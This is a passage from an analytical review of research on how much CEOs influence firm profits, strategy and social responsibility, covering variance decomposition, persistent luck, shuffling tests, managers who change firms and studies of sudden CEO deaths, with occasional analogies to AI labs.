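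A multilevel model gives a similar result. It estimates how much CEOs' averages would differ through yearly noise alone and counts only the variation beyond that as a CEO effect. With this model, Quigley and Graffin found a CEO effect of 21.8 percent in the real data and 0.1 percent in the random data. If luck were independent from year to year, these results would be enough to show that they are right.

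The same correction considerably lowers the highest estimates. The CEO-in-context method describes a firm's situation with a handful of parameters but gives each CEO a separate one, so nearly all the overfitting is in the CEO effect. Hambrick and Quigley had 830 CEOs in 4,866 firm-years, and adjusting for that many parameters lowers their estimate from 38.5 percent to about 30 percent. In Keller and colleagues' larger sample, the adjustment also lowered the CEO effect but barely changed the other effects.

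### Luck that lasts

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that even with better methods, the CEO effect is hard to distinguish from chance, by which he means influences on performance that are completely outside the CEO's control. His first test used independent random numbers that followed a bell curve, so a good year didn't help predict the next. Under what he calls "more realistic assumptions" about chance, he found the CEO effect "almost indistinguishable" from chance whichever method he used. The strength of this conclusion therefore depends on how realistic those assumptions are.

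The most obvious way in which real luck departs from independent draws is that it lasts. A court ruling against a rival's patent, say, may lift a firm's profits for years. Suppose a CEO serves five years, each year's luck has a variance of 1, and luck correlates at r from one year to the next, at r² over two years, and so on. The variance of the CEO's average luck is then

(5 + 2 × (4r + 3r² + 2r³ + r⁴)) ÷ 25.

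With r = 0 this is 0.20, so four-fifths of the variance averages out. With r = 0.6 it is 13.08 ÷ 25, or 0.52, so more than half remains. Adjusted R-squared and ordinary multilevel models don't correct for this because they estimate luck from how much results vary within each tenure, whereas lasting luck raises or lowers results across the whole tenure.

In Quigley and Graffin's data, CEOs average 5.6 years and firms 14.5, and year, industry and firm leave about 67 percent of the variance unexplained. To estimate how much of their 13.0 percent could be luck of this kind, the calculation below gives the adjusted CEO effect we would see if all CEOs served equally long and all the unexplained variance were luck.

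| Correlation of luck from one year to the next | Variance left in a five-year average | CEO effect from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.17 | 26% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 52% | 16% |
| 0.69 | 60% | 20% |

A year-to-year correlation a little above 0.5 would produce Quigley and Graffin's entire 13.0 percent even if no CEO mattered. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, measured correlations at large US companies of 0.17 for ROA and 0.69 for operating ROA, which is based on operating profit. At the lower value, luck explains about 3 of the 13 points, and at the higher one it could explain all of them. Quigley and Graffin used ROA, but they dropped the most extreme results, and one-off disasters tend to weaken the correlation between years, so the correlation in their data may be higher than 0.17. But an able CEO who lifts profits for several years also makes results persist,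 so both values probably overstate how long luck lasts.

Quigley and Graffin concede that they have not accounted for events that happen to coincide with a CEO's tenure. They suggest that these would mostly cancel out over many CEOs, because luck can hide a distinctive leader as easily as it can make an ordinary one look distinctive. Luck can hide an individual CEO's ability, but if it is independent of ability, it still increases the variance across CEOs. Suppose half of all CEOs add 2 points to ROA and half subtract 2, and luck independently adds or subtracts another 2. The four equally likely results are +4, 0, 0 and −4. Half of the CEOs now look average, yet the variance is 8, compared with 4 from ability alone. Luck and ability would offset each other only if weaker CEOs tended to have better luck.

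Bolinger and colleagues answered Fitza differently in *CEO Effects on Firm Value and Its Components*. They found that all their CEO and firm effects were statistically significant and inferred that chance was a very unlikely explanation. Berry and Fowler's simulations show why statistical significance isn't enough. They simulated outcomes that were unrelated to leaders, with the previous year's outcome given a weight of only 0.2 in each new one. The F test, a standard significance test, gave significant leader effects far more often than it should have. It was reliable only when the years were independent.

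### Shuffling the order of CEOs

Berry and Fowler's own test doesn't assume how long luck lasts. It leaves each firm's results in their true order and shuffles the order of its CEOs, keeping each tenure intact. If leaders matter, shifts between good and bad periods should coincide with actual changes of CEO, and the real order should explain more variance than the shuffled ones. Lasting luck should increase the variance explained by the real and shuffled orders equally.

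If a firm earned 8, 8 and 2 percent over three years, with CEO A in charge for the first two and CEO B for the third, the two CEOs explain all the variance. If B had come first, A's average would be 5 percent, and the CEOs would explain only a quarter of the variance. This comparison proves nothing for one firm, since there are only two possible orders, but it becomes informative over hundreds of firms.

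Shuffled data also show that adjusted R-squared can be badly misleading. Berry and Fowler put the terms of US mayors in random order and still got an adjusted R-squared of 0.525 for city employment, and 0.209 after removing each city's average. With the terms in their true order, the fit was no better than chance would predict.

The test gave a significant result for only one of nine financial outcomes, cash holdings, at nearly 600 US firms between 1970 and 2015. Even that is weak evidence, because nine independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The same method did find effects of national leaders on economic growth and of sports coaches on winning, so it can detect some leader effects.

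This is the most serious evidence against a large CEO effect on profits. Quigley and Graffin's 13.0 percent of all variance is about 19 percent of the variance within firms. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, their test reliably detected effects of 15 percent in most settings, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as Quigley and Graffin's. It could easily have missed an effect of 5 percent. Firms whose CEOs all served equally long also add no information to the test, and as Berry and Fowler ran it, it counts only results from a CEO's own years in office. If boards choose so carefully that all their CEOs are about equally good, the test will find no effect, even though a person picked at random might still ruin the company.

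Boards could also bias the test by dismissing CEOs after bad luck. Berry and Fowler found little sign of this. About 11 percent of CEOs left in a typical year, and an ROA one standard deviation higher lowered the chance of leaving by only half a percentage point. In simulations with that pattern and no leader effects, the test falsely detected a CEO effect on ROA 3.5 percent of the time.

Rönkkö and colleagues, whose model directly allows for persistence, were less sceptical than Berry and Fowler. A modest CEO effect could reconcile the two studies. Fitza was right that the usual estimates contain a great deal of chance, but he subtracted too much to reach his figure of 3.9 to 5.0 percent. Quigley and Graffin showed that independent yearly noise can't explain the CEO effect, but they didn't establish how much of their 13.0 percent estimate reflects luck that persisted from year to year.

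### Checks to run on any estimate

A reader who meets a new CEO effect can make some of these checks with the numbers in the paper. Others need the data.

1. **Work out what noise would give.** Subtract the number of firms from the number of CEOs and divide by the number of firm-years minus one. If the reported effect isn't well above the result, it is no evidence that leaders matter. Small samples fare worst, including any that researchers could assemble for AI labs. Ten firms with 25 CEOs over 100 firm-years would show a CEO effect of about 15 percent in random numbers.
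2. **Look for the adjusted figure, and ask whether noise is equal everywhere.** Adjusted R-squared assumes that it is. If turbulent firms also change CEOs more often, the correction will usually be too small. *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018) shows the size of the problem in research on wages. Differences between employers seemed to account for about 20 percent of the variance in pay, but for 16 percent after a correction that assumes equal noise and 13 percent after one that doesn't.
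3. **Find out what happened to very short tenures.** The estimate should come both with and without CEOs who have only one year in the data.
4. **Measure how long good and bad spells last within firms.** If the correlation between neighbouring years is 0.5 or more, an adjusted effect of 10 or 15 percent could be luck alone. At 0.1 or 0.2 most of it would survive.
5. **Shuffle whole tenures.** Shuffling single years destroys the persistence that the test is meant to allow for. A null result should come with the smallest effect that the test could reliably have found.
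6. **Predict results that the model has not seen.** *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* did this for 1,245 firms and 1,779 CEOs over 20 years. Adding information about the CEO to information about the firm brought no substantive gain in accuracy, and close to 100 alternative models and specifications gave consistent results. Prediction is a demanding test when tenures are short, because the model has only a few years from which to learn what a particular CEO is like.

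## Measuring leaders' influence on strategy and social responsibility

Profit is a poor measure of how much leaders influence what a firm does. A CEO can decide to double the research budget, but whether this raises return on assets depends on the success of the research, what rivals launch and the state of the economy when the product goes on sale. Two leaders may also run a firm very differently and earn the same profit. If one spends $50 million a year on advertising, her successor spends it on cleaner factories, and customers reward both equally, a study that measures only profit will detect no effect from the succession.

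Researchers can avoid this problem by studying conduct directly. In *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes*, Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) argue for studying social responsibility, which they say chance does not affect because it results from a deliberate decision. That claim is too strong, because a scandal at a rival or a few profitable years can change what any leader would decide, and such conditions often last as long as a CEO's tenure. Luck can therefore still influence the decision, even though studying conduct excludes the luck that affects its results.

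### Following managers who change firms

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, looked for habits that managers carry from one employer to the next. Suppose debt usually makes up 30 percent of a firm's capital, but 38 percent while a particular finance chief is there. She then moves to a firm where debt is usually 20 percent, and it rises to 28 percent. The eight-point increase at both firms seems to be due to her. If debt at the new firm had instead fallen to 12 percent, her average effect would be zero. If a manager never moves, researchers can't separate the effect of her habits from whatever else was happening at the firm during her years there.

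For each policy, Bertrand and Schoar estimated the equation

yᵢₜ = αₜ + γᵢ + βXᵢₜ + λ(CEO) + λ(CFO) + λ(other) + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the policy of firm i in year t, αₜ is the effect of the year and γᵢ is the firm's usual level. Xᵢₜ represents characteristics of the firm that change over time, such as size and cash flow. The three λ terms are the effects of managers who moved, grouped by whether their last job was CEO, chief financial officer (CFO) or another senior executive role, and εᵢₜ is the remainder.

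The data cover large US firms from 1969 to 1999. Bertrand and Schoar found slightly over 500 managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms, and about 600 firms that had employed them. Only 117 of the managers moved from one CEO post to another. The table shows the share of variance explained (adjusted R-squared) for some of the policies.

| Policy or outcome | Without managers | With CEOs who moved | With all managers who moved | Carry-over to the next firm |
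|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 91% | 94% | 96% | 0.05 |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% | 0.49 |
| Debt | 39% | 39% | 41% | 0.40 |
| Cash holdings | 77% | 78% | 80% | 0.74 |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Research and development | 78% | 79% | 83% | 0.65 |
| Overheads relative to sales | 46% | 83% | 83% | 0.14 |
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% | 0.31 |

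Dividends seem to depend mostly on the CEO, but acquisitions depend more on other executives. Among those executives, chief operating officers and heads of divisions accounted for most of the effect. CFOs had the strongest effect on interest coverage, a firm's earnings relative to the interest it owes. These results support Hambrick and Mason's original view that the whole top team matters, so a study of CEOs alone can miss much of individuals' influence.

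The last column comes from a separate test of whether managers took the same approach when they changed firms. Bertrand and Schoar measured how far each policy departed from what the model predicted while a manager was at her old firm, and used that departure to predict the one at her new firm. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the whole departure reappeared, and 0 that none of it did. Four-fifths reappeared for dividends, but only about a seventh did for overheads, even though adding CEOs to the model had raised the explained variance for overheads by 37 points. Explained variance can therefore rise a lot even when managers don't take a consistent approach from firm to firm.

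Bertrand and Schoar also repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined the new firm three years early and left on the day she actually arrived. The coefficients fell to between −0.02 and 0.11, so the changes did not begin before the manager came. But a board that has already decided to buy up competitors may wait until the experienced acquirer it has hired arrives. For this reason, Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have estimated managers' causal effect.

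They also found that managers with an MBA followed more aggressive strategies on average. That fits both theories. The degree is part of a manager's background, as upper echelons theory requires, and business schools teach the same methods to thousands of future managers, which is a normative pressure.

### Assigning managers to the wrong firms

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate these results and generally found weaker effects. They then ran a placebo test, in which they randomly assigned managers' periods of employment to firms where those managers had never worked. If the method detects personal style, shuffling the data this way should remove most of its explanatory power. However, the results from the shuffled data were generally as strong as those from the real data.

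A simple example shows how invented careers can explain so much of the variation in debt. Say debt is 8 points above its usual level during five years at one firm and 2 points above it during five years at an unrelated firm. If a researcher pretends that the same manager ran both, her estimated effect is 5 points. The squared departures at the two firms add up to 8² + 2² = 68 for each year of service, and her effect accounts for 2 × 5² = 50 of that, or 74 percent. If debt at the unrelated firm had instead been 2 points below its usual level, her effect would be 3 points and would account for 18 of the 68, or 26 percent. The two cases are equally likely when the pairing is random, so an imaginary manager explains half of the variation on average.

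Adjusted R-squared does not remove all of this, because a firm's debt tends to stay high or low for several years. Even so, if managers had a real style, their real careers would explain more of the variation than shuffled ones. For example, if managers' deviations at their two firms correlated at 0.4, real careers would explain (1 + 0.4) ÷ 2, or 70 percent, of the variation in this simplified case, compared with 50 percent for shuffled ones. Jarosiewicz and Ross generally found no such gap. They conclude that the apparent power of managers may be largely a statistical artefact, but acknowledge that style may be too complex to show up in financial data.

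Their test weakens the evidence from gains in explained variance more than the evidence from carry-over coefficients, because randomly pairing firms should give a carry-over of about zero. But the carry-over is also disputed. Carow (2024) reports in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables* that Fee, Hadlock and Pierce could not confirm the strong correlation between a manager's effects at the old and the new employer.

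Carow also found that shuffling can hide real effects. In simulated data where people did influence their firms but few of them moved, shuffling barely reduced the explained variance. He recommends simulating an outcome with known personal effects for the same people and firms, then comparing how much explained variance shuffling removes from the simulated outcome and from the real one. This problem is probably less serious for Bertrand and Schoar's design, which estimates effects only for people who moved, than for methods that also include the movers' colleagues.

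Coles and Li (2023), in *An Empirical Assessment of Empirical Corporate Finance*, used one of those wider methods. When a manager moves between two firms, researchers can estimate each firm's usual level, and then the effects of other executives at both firms, including those who stayed. Across 20 areas of corporate finance, managers' explanatory share ranged from 0.155 for firm risk to 0.579 for how strongly executives' wealth depends on the firm's performance. The high share for pay is unsurprising, since a pay contract depends partly on the executive who signs it.

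Some of the better recent evidence for personal style nevertheless comes from research on risk. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) followed 1,683 managers who moved among 1,675 US firms between 1992 and 2016 to study their effect on beta, a measure of how strongly a firm's shares move with the whole stock market. Firm and year explained 42.9 percent of the variance in beta. Adding CEOs raised this to 45.6 percent, and adding the other executives raised it to 50.1 percent. A manager at the 25th percentile lowered beta by about 0.20 and one at the 75th raised it by about 0.16, while the standard deviation across the sample was 0.52.

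On their own, these figures are open to the same doubt as Bertrand and Schoar's. But Schoar and her colleagues also found that managers who had started their careers in a recession had effects on beta that were 0.24 lower on average. This result is harder to dismiss as an artefact, because there is no obvious reason why random changes in a firm's beta would match the state of the economy when its finance chief left university. It could still reflect boards that wanted less risk and hired cautious people. Schoar and her colleagues found no sign of such hiring in the characteristics they could observe, but they could not rule it out.

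### CEOs and social responsibility scores

Corporate social responsibility means voluntary policies that benefit people other than the firm's owners and go beyond what the law requires. It is the closest parallel in this research to an AI lab's voluntary safety measures, which also cost money and depend heavily on the firm's choices. CEOs often take charge of it. Wernicke and colleagues cite a 2007 United Nations survey in which 71 percent of firms named the CEO as responsible for developing their social responsibility strategy.

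Their main data are ratings by the investment research firm KLD, which gives US companies a 1 or a 0 on each item in a list of strengths and a list of concerns. The items cover community, diversity, employees, environment, human rights and products. A firm with six strengths and four concerns scores 2. The sample covers 1,199 CEOs at 819 firms between 1993 and 2015, for a total of 6,909 firm-years.

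Wernicke and colleagues used Hambrick and Quigley's CEO-in-context method, which judges CEOs against what they inherited. They added the year to the model first, then the average social responsibility score of the other firms in the industry that year. Next, they added three measures of the firm from the two years before the CEO started: its social responsibility score, its ROA and its ratio of current assets to current liabilities, which indicates how much money it had to spare. They added the CEO last and used adjusted R-squared throughout. They repeated the analysis with ratings from another provider, Asset4, for 380 CEOs at 298 firms.

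| Score | Year | Industry | Inherited firm | CEO | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLD, strengths minus concerns | 3.9% | 4.1% | 33.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| KLD, strengths only | 1.5% | 2.4% | 49.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% |
| KLD, concerns only | 9.3% | 13.5% | 35.7% | 21.2% | 20.3% |
| Asset4 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 42.7% | 30.3% | 11.9% |

The CEO effect was smallest (21.2 percent) for concerns, which record harmful conduct. Industry mattered much more for concerns than for strengths. This makes sense because a CEO can start a volunteering scheme within months, but an oil refinery will pollute more than a software company whoever runs it. If safety at AI labs is similar, a new leader could change a lab's research grants or published commitments more easily than the risks of building powerful models.

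The CEO effect on the main KLD score was slightly lower, at 26.9 percent, in a subsample where the previous CEO had died, fallen ill or retired normally. It was somewhat higher where CEOs had more freedom. Wernicke and colleagues conclude that CEOs significantly influence social responsibility. They also report estimates from other methods so that readers can choose among them.

### Why conduct gives the same CEO effect as profit

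Comparable methods give almost identical estimates of the CEO effect on conduct and on profit. If profit is too far removed from the CEO's decisions to measure the CEO's influence well, the effect on conduct should be larger.

| Method | CEO effect on ROA | CEO effect on KLD score |
|---|---|---|
| CEO entered last, adjusted | 13.0% (Quigley and Graffin) | 12.7% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% (Quigley and Graffin) | 22.3% |
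| CEO in context, adjusted | about 30% (Hambrick and Quigley) | 29.8% |

The samples differ, so some of this agreement may be coincidence. But changing the method more than doubles the estimate, while changing the outcome from profit to social responsibility barely changes it. CEOs are unlikely to have exactly as much influence over profits, which depend on customers and rivals, as over charitable programmes. The size of the effect may depend largely on the method.

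The CEO in context method can produce an effect of about this size even if no CEO has any influence, as long as scores drift over time. Suppose a firm's score correlates at r with its score a year later, at r² with its score two years later, and so on, and every CEO serves six years, about the average in the KLD sample. Controlling for the average score in the two years before each CEO started would then give the adjusted results below. The bottom row shows the real KLD results as shares of the variance that year and industry don't explain.

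| Correlation from one year to the next | Inherited firm | CEO | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Real KLD scores | 37% | 32% | 31% |

The real results closely resemble those of a score that drifts slowly by itself. The calculation might also explain a pattern that Wernicke and colleagues find remarkable. The CEO effect stayed between 26.4 and 28.3 percent across KLD's six categories, while the inherited firm's share ranged from 6.1 to 33.1 percent. The CEO's share also varies much less than the inherited firm's in the table.

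CEOs may still influence these scores, because a CEO who commits her firm to cleaner factories also makes its score last. To distinguish this influence from persistence that has other causes, researchers could use Berry and Fowler's test, which shuffles the order of each firm's CEOs and checks whether scores shift when the CEO actually changes. Wernicke and colleagues did not report such a test. They used Bertrand and Schoar's method, which requires scores to move in the same direction at each firm a manager joins, and estimated a CEO effect of 6.8 percent. That estimate is based on only 48 CEOs who changed firms, and Jarosiewicz and Ross's placebo results also apply to it.

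### Leaders' politics and their firms' conduct

Studying what CEOs believe can avoid part of this problem. Drift can make a firm's conduct appear to depend on who is in charge, but there is no reason to expect drift to increase social responsibility under CEOs with particular convictions. Such a study also tests upper echelons theory more directly than estimating a CEO effect does.

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, inferred US chief executives' politics from the political donations they made before taking the job. Donations are still a proxy for beliefs, but a much closer one than age or education. Because the donations came first, the firm's later conduct could not have influenced them. Firms with liberal CEOs made greater advances in social responsibility than firms with conservative ones.

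The difference was clearest when firms performed poorly. Liberal CEOs kept up their support for social responsibility, while conservative CEOs cut it back. In an extract published by Social Science Space (2013), the researchers call the conservatives "fair weather supporters" who treat such programmes as optional. This comes close to Hambrick and Mason's account of how two leaders can draw different conclusions from the same bad results. It also suggests that a leader's convictions are easier to detect in hard times, because in good years even leaders who merely tolerate a cause may fund it.

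Even seemingly unconditional support for social responsibility may depend on who governs the country. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019), a study of 751 US CEOs, also found more responsible and less irresponsible conduct under liberal CEOs. But according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the White House affects corporate social responsibility*, left-leaning CEOs' efforts fell by 18 percent when the president shared their politics. Perhaps they thought the government was now dealing with the problems. If so, the same political beliefs led to different conduct under different presidents, and a study that covered only one presidency would have misjudged their effect.

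The CEO's politics may also be a proxy for those of everyone else at the firm. Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017), in *Red, blue, and purple firms*, measured the politics of Fortune 500 companies by their employees' donations and found that these predicted advances in social responsibility. The link was stronger in firms that depended heavily on skilled staff. Liberal engineers may push for social responsibility programmes under any CEO, and a firm full of them may also be more likely to choose a liberal CEO. Other studies have found that a CEO's politics did not predict social responsibility, so the link between the two is less certain than the 2013 results suggest.

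Boards are another possible explanation, since a board that wants a more responsible firm could choose a CEO who shares that aim. Wernicke and colleagues cite several studies that looked for signs of this, for example after scandals, and found none. These findings count against the explanation, but a board's intentions are hard to observe, and finding no sign of selection is weaker evidence than a case in which the board had no choice.

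Two CEOs with the same convictions could lead their firms in different directions because their personalities differ. Wernicke and colleagues review research that links narcissism in CEOs to more social responsibility and hubris to less. Narcissism also seems to strengthen the effect of a CEO's liberal politics on social responsibility. A narcissist may want public admiration for good works, while an overconfident CEO may not think the firm needs anyone's goodwill.

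### What outside ratings miss

Most of this evidence on conduct depends on ratings by outside agencies. KLD's yes-or-no items don't record how outstanding a firm's qualities are, so a company that only just qualifies for an environmental strength gets the same 1 as one that spends ten times as much. Subtracting concerns from strengths loses more information. A firm with six strengths and four concerns gets the same score as one with two strengths and no concerns, although the difference might matter a lot to people who live near the first firm's factories.

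Agencies also change what they count. KLD expanded its coverage in 2003, its methods changed in 2010, and the number of possible strengths and concerns varied over the years. Wernicke and colleagues rescaled the scores for the changing number of items and still found a CEO effect of 29.1 percent. Rescaling can't correct for what the agency never examined, or for harm it discovered only after the responsible CEO had left, which would count against the successor.

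A rating may also reflect how well a firm presents itself. If a new CEO publishes policies that her predecessor had followed quietly, the score may rise even though employees and neighbours notice no change. The CEO would then have had a real effect, but only on the firm's publicity.

Asset4's scores also make it harder to compare the two theories, because they can hide firms becoming more alike. Each year the agency converts a firm's performance into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average of all the firms covered. Suppose the agency covers only three firms, which spend 2, 4 and 6 percent of their budgets on social programmes and, ten years later, 9, 10 and 11 percent. Their z-scores are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2 in both years, even though their average spending has more than doubled and the gaps between them have halved, as the theory of institutional isomorphism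 would predict.

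## Using deaths and other unplanned departures to test for cause

Boards often change the leader and the strategy together. Suppose the directors of a chemicals company decide to halve its debt, then replace the CEO with a cautious finance chief. Debt falls for the next three years. A researcher using variance decomposition would attribute the fall to the new CEO, as would one who tests whether changes in strategy coincide with successions. But the directors had decided to lower the debt before they met her, and if she had turned the job down, they would have hired someone else to cut the debt.

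Researchers call a departure endogenous if it arises from the firm's own situation or decisions. Dismissals are endogenous, including the OpenAI board's brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023. An exogenous departure has a cause unrelated to the firm's condition, such as a plane crash. If the firm changes course after an exogenous departure, the board's earlier plans are a much less likely explanation than after a dismissal.

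### What a sudden death compares

Ideally, researchers would pick firms at random, replace their CEOs and compare them with similar firms that kept theirs. Sudden deaths come close to this because chance largely decides which firms lose their CEOs and when. For *Good and Bad CEOs*, a 2023 working paper revised in May 2026, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth searched news reports and company filings for CEOs of US public firms who died in office between 1980 and 2012. They found 449, of whom 152 died suddenly, with no earlier report of ill health. Half of the sudden deaths were heart attacks and a quarter were accidents. They excluded ten suicides, which trouble at the firm might have caused, and found no sign of poor share returns in the two years before the sudden deaths.

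The board, rather than chance, chooses the successor, so a study of deaths compares the late CEO with whoever the board can find, and its estimate includes the disruption of the handover. If both CEOs would have spent a tenth of revenue on research, research spending won't change, even if each had complete control of the budget. A small effect can therefore mean that CEOs have little power, or that the field has plenty of candidates who would use their power in the same way.

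### No unusual change on average

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) compared exogenous and endogenous departures in a large panel of US firms. After exogenous departures, changes in firms' policies were no more variable than usual. An earlier version of the study covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and found no significant abnormal change in asset growth, investment, debt or profitability, according to Small's *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011). The published study included 109 CEO deaths, by Jenter and colleagues' count, and these also led to no unusual change in performance or policy.

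Policies did change unusually much after endogenous departures, and they changed more where the firm could probably choose from a larger pool of candidates. If any competent manager could carry out the board's plan, the size of the pool shouldn't matter. Fee and colleagues therefore suggest that a CEO's style does affect policy, and that the board anticipates this. On this reading, the finance chief at the chemicals company did help bring debt down, but the directors hired her because they expected her to, so anyone who wanted the company to borrow less should have approached the directors.

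In the same study, Fee and colleagues could not reproduce Bertrand and Schoar's results on managers who change firms. They conclude that standard F tests are unsuitable for detecting managers' style. These tests also gave misleading results in Berry and Fowler's later simulations.

### How a zero average can hide large effects

A successor may be better or worse than the CEO who died, so the average change is a poor measure of how much leaders matter. Suppose four firms lose their CEOs. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each firm's return on assets (ROA) would have changed anyway and how much the successor adds or subtracts.

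| Firm | Change without a death | Successor's effect | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| B | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| C | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| D | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The average observed change is zero, as it would be if leaders made no difference. The average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, does show a difference, because it is 3 points and would have been 2 if nobody had died. But the extra 1 point is only a third of the successors' true effect, because ordinary ups and downs offset most of that effect at firms B and C. When the two influences are independent, their squares add up to the average squared change: 2² + 3² = 13.

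Share prices followed much the same pattern after real deaths. For 145 of the sudden deaths, Jenter and colleagues measured the firm's share return over four trading days around the announcement, minus the market's return. The average was −1.0 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a tenth of the firms lost at least 13 percent and another tenth gained at least 11 percent. In an ordinary four-day period, those thresholds were about 6 percent in each direction for the same firms.

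The average movement, ignoring its sign, was 7.59 percent around the deaths and 4.02 percent in the ordinary period. The 3.6-point difference understates the effect, for the reason just given. If news of a death is independent of other news, and the price movements caused by each have similarly shaped distributions, the typical effect is √(7.59² − 4.02²), or about 6.4 percent of the value of the firm's shares. In *What death can tell*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2014) also used sudden deaths, and estimated that the standard deviation of executives' skill is 5.6 percent of firm value. They treat this as an upper limit because their method attributes to skill all the variation in returns around a death.

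Accounting data show a similar pattern in a smaller sample. Jenter and colleagues followed about 110 firms from the last financial year before a sudden death to two years after it, and compared each with firms of similar size, usually in the same industry. On average, ROA, which they calculate from operating profit, fell by only 0.1 points, and profit margins fell by 0.5. But the typical change was larger than at the comparison firms, by 1.3 points for ROA and 3.9 for margins. These differences are substantial, since half of the firms had earned an ROA of 6 percent or less before the death.

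Fee and colleagues looked at variability as well as averages and found no such effect, perhaps partly because their 109 deaths included CEOs who had been ill for some time. Half of the firms had more than four months between the CEO's illness becoming public and the CEO dying or stepping down. A sick CEO may neglect the business in that time, while the board prepares a successor. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual change in performance after deaths that followed an illness, either on average or in its spread, so mixing them with sudden deaths would dilute any effect. Fee and colleagues also counted ordinary retirements in parts of their analysis, and those give a board even longer to find someone similar.

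### Which deaths investors welcomed

*Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs' importance* (Gilroy, 2016) reports that the value of the sweet maker Tootsie Roll rose by 7 percent, or about $140 million, when its chairman and CEO, Melvin Gordon, died unexpectedly in January 2015. If boards always employed the best available person at a fair price, no CEO's death could raise a company's value. A gain suggests that shareholders expected the successor to do better or to cost less.

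Lower pay for the successor doesn't seem to explain many of the gains. In the 48 cases where Jenter and colleagues could compare the late CEO's pay with the successor's, adjusting for the difference made the largest gains bigger. The gains also don't seem to come from the death of a powerful founder who had been blocking a profitable sale of the firm. Firms were no more likely than similar ones to find a buyer within three years of a sudden death, even where the share price had jumped.

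Age made a large difference to investors' reactions, especially when the CEO had founded the firm.

| Age of the CEO who died | Founders | Other CEOs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 59 | −5.9% | −2.4% | −3.4% |
| 59 to 65 | +0.3% | +0.2% | +0.3% |
| Over 65 | +7.0% | +2.2% | +4.4% |

The average reaction was −1.0 percent for both founders and other CEOs, so the averages alone would not show that founders differ. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which would magnify the effects of both good and bad ones. The table includes only 11 founders over 65, so the 7.0 percent is a rough figure. But the accounting data show a similar pattern. ROA changed by about 3 points more after a founder's death than after another CEO's, with rises and falls that roughly cancelled out.

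To check whether investors were right about how much CEOs matter, the researchers sorted the sudden deaths into three groups by share price reaction. Relative to similar firms, ROA later fell by 3.2 percentage points in the group with the worst reactions and rose by 2.0 points in the group with the best. Over three years, firms in the worst group went bankrupt, closed or lost their stock exchange listing 8.5 points more often than similar firms, and those in the best group did so 5.7 points less often.

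The results for ROA are good evidence that investors knew something about the CEOs. The 14.2-point gap in failure rates is weaker evidence, because only 12 of the 138 firms failed and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6 times in 100. Some of the firms whose shares fell furthest may also have already been fragile in ways that matching on size and industry doesn't capture.

### Reactions since 1950

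*Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, 2017) studied 240 sudden deaths of US chief executives between 1950 and 2009. The average share-price reaction stayed close to zero throughout, but the average size of the reactions, ignoring whether prices rose or fell, more than doubled. The table compares the size of these reactions with the size of reactions to other deaths.

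| Who died | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO, suddenly | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| CEO, not suddenly | 2.4% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Board chair who was not CEO | 2.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

Quigley and colleagues infer that shareholders have come to see CEOs as more influential. But their figures don't subtract ordinary price movements, so the figures would also rise if individual firms' shares had become more volatile. The researchers answer that markets as a whole have not become much more volatile. Individual firms' shares could still have done so, and those firms' profits did grow more variable over the same decades.

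The other two rows provide a rough check. Between the first period and the second, reactions to all three kinds of death grew by similar proportions, so that increase may have had nothing to do with CEOs' influence. Between the second and the third, only the reaction to sudden CEO deaths kept growing. This later rise is better evidence for their conclusion, and it coincides with the growth in the CEO effect on ROA that Quigley and Hambrick found. But it is based on 70 deaths in the last period.

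### Lower profits in Denmark and at start-ups

In some settings, even the average effect is clearly negative. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010) matched company accounts with the Danish civil register and identified 1,015 CEOs who died between 1994 and 2002. Operating profit relative to assets fell by 1.7 percentage points after these deaths, and investment and sales growth also fell. The deaths of other board members had no robust effect. Profits fell at firms of all sizes, so the result isn't limited to tiny companies that depended on one person.

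The US results do not really contradict this. With about 110 firms, the margin of error on Jenter and colleagues' average change in ROA is around 2 points either way, so they could easily have missed a fall as large as the Danish one. The Danish estimate is probably too low, because the data don't separate sudden deaths from expected ones.

A fall in profits after a death may mean only that the firm needs someone in charge who knows the job, not that it would have acted differently under another leader. The Danish effect disappears from the third year on, which looks more like a costly handover than a lasting difference between two people. Bennedsen and colleagues also found that profits fell by 0.7 points when a close relative of the CEO died, even though the same person still ran the firm, presumably with less time and attention for it.

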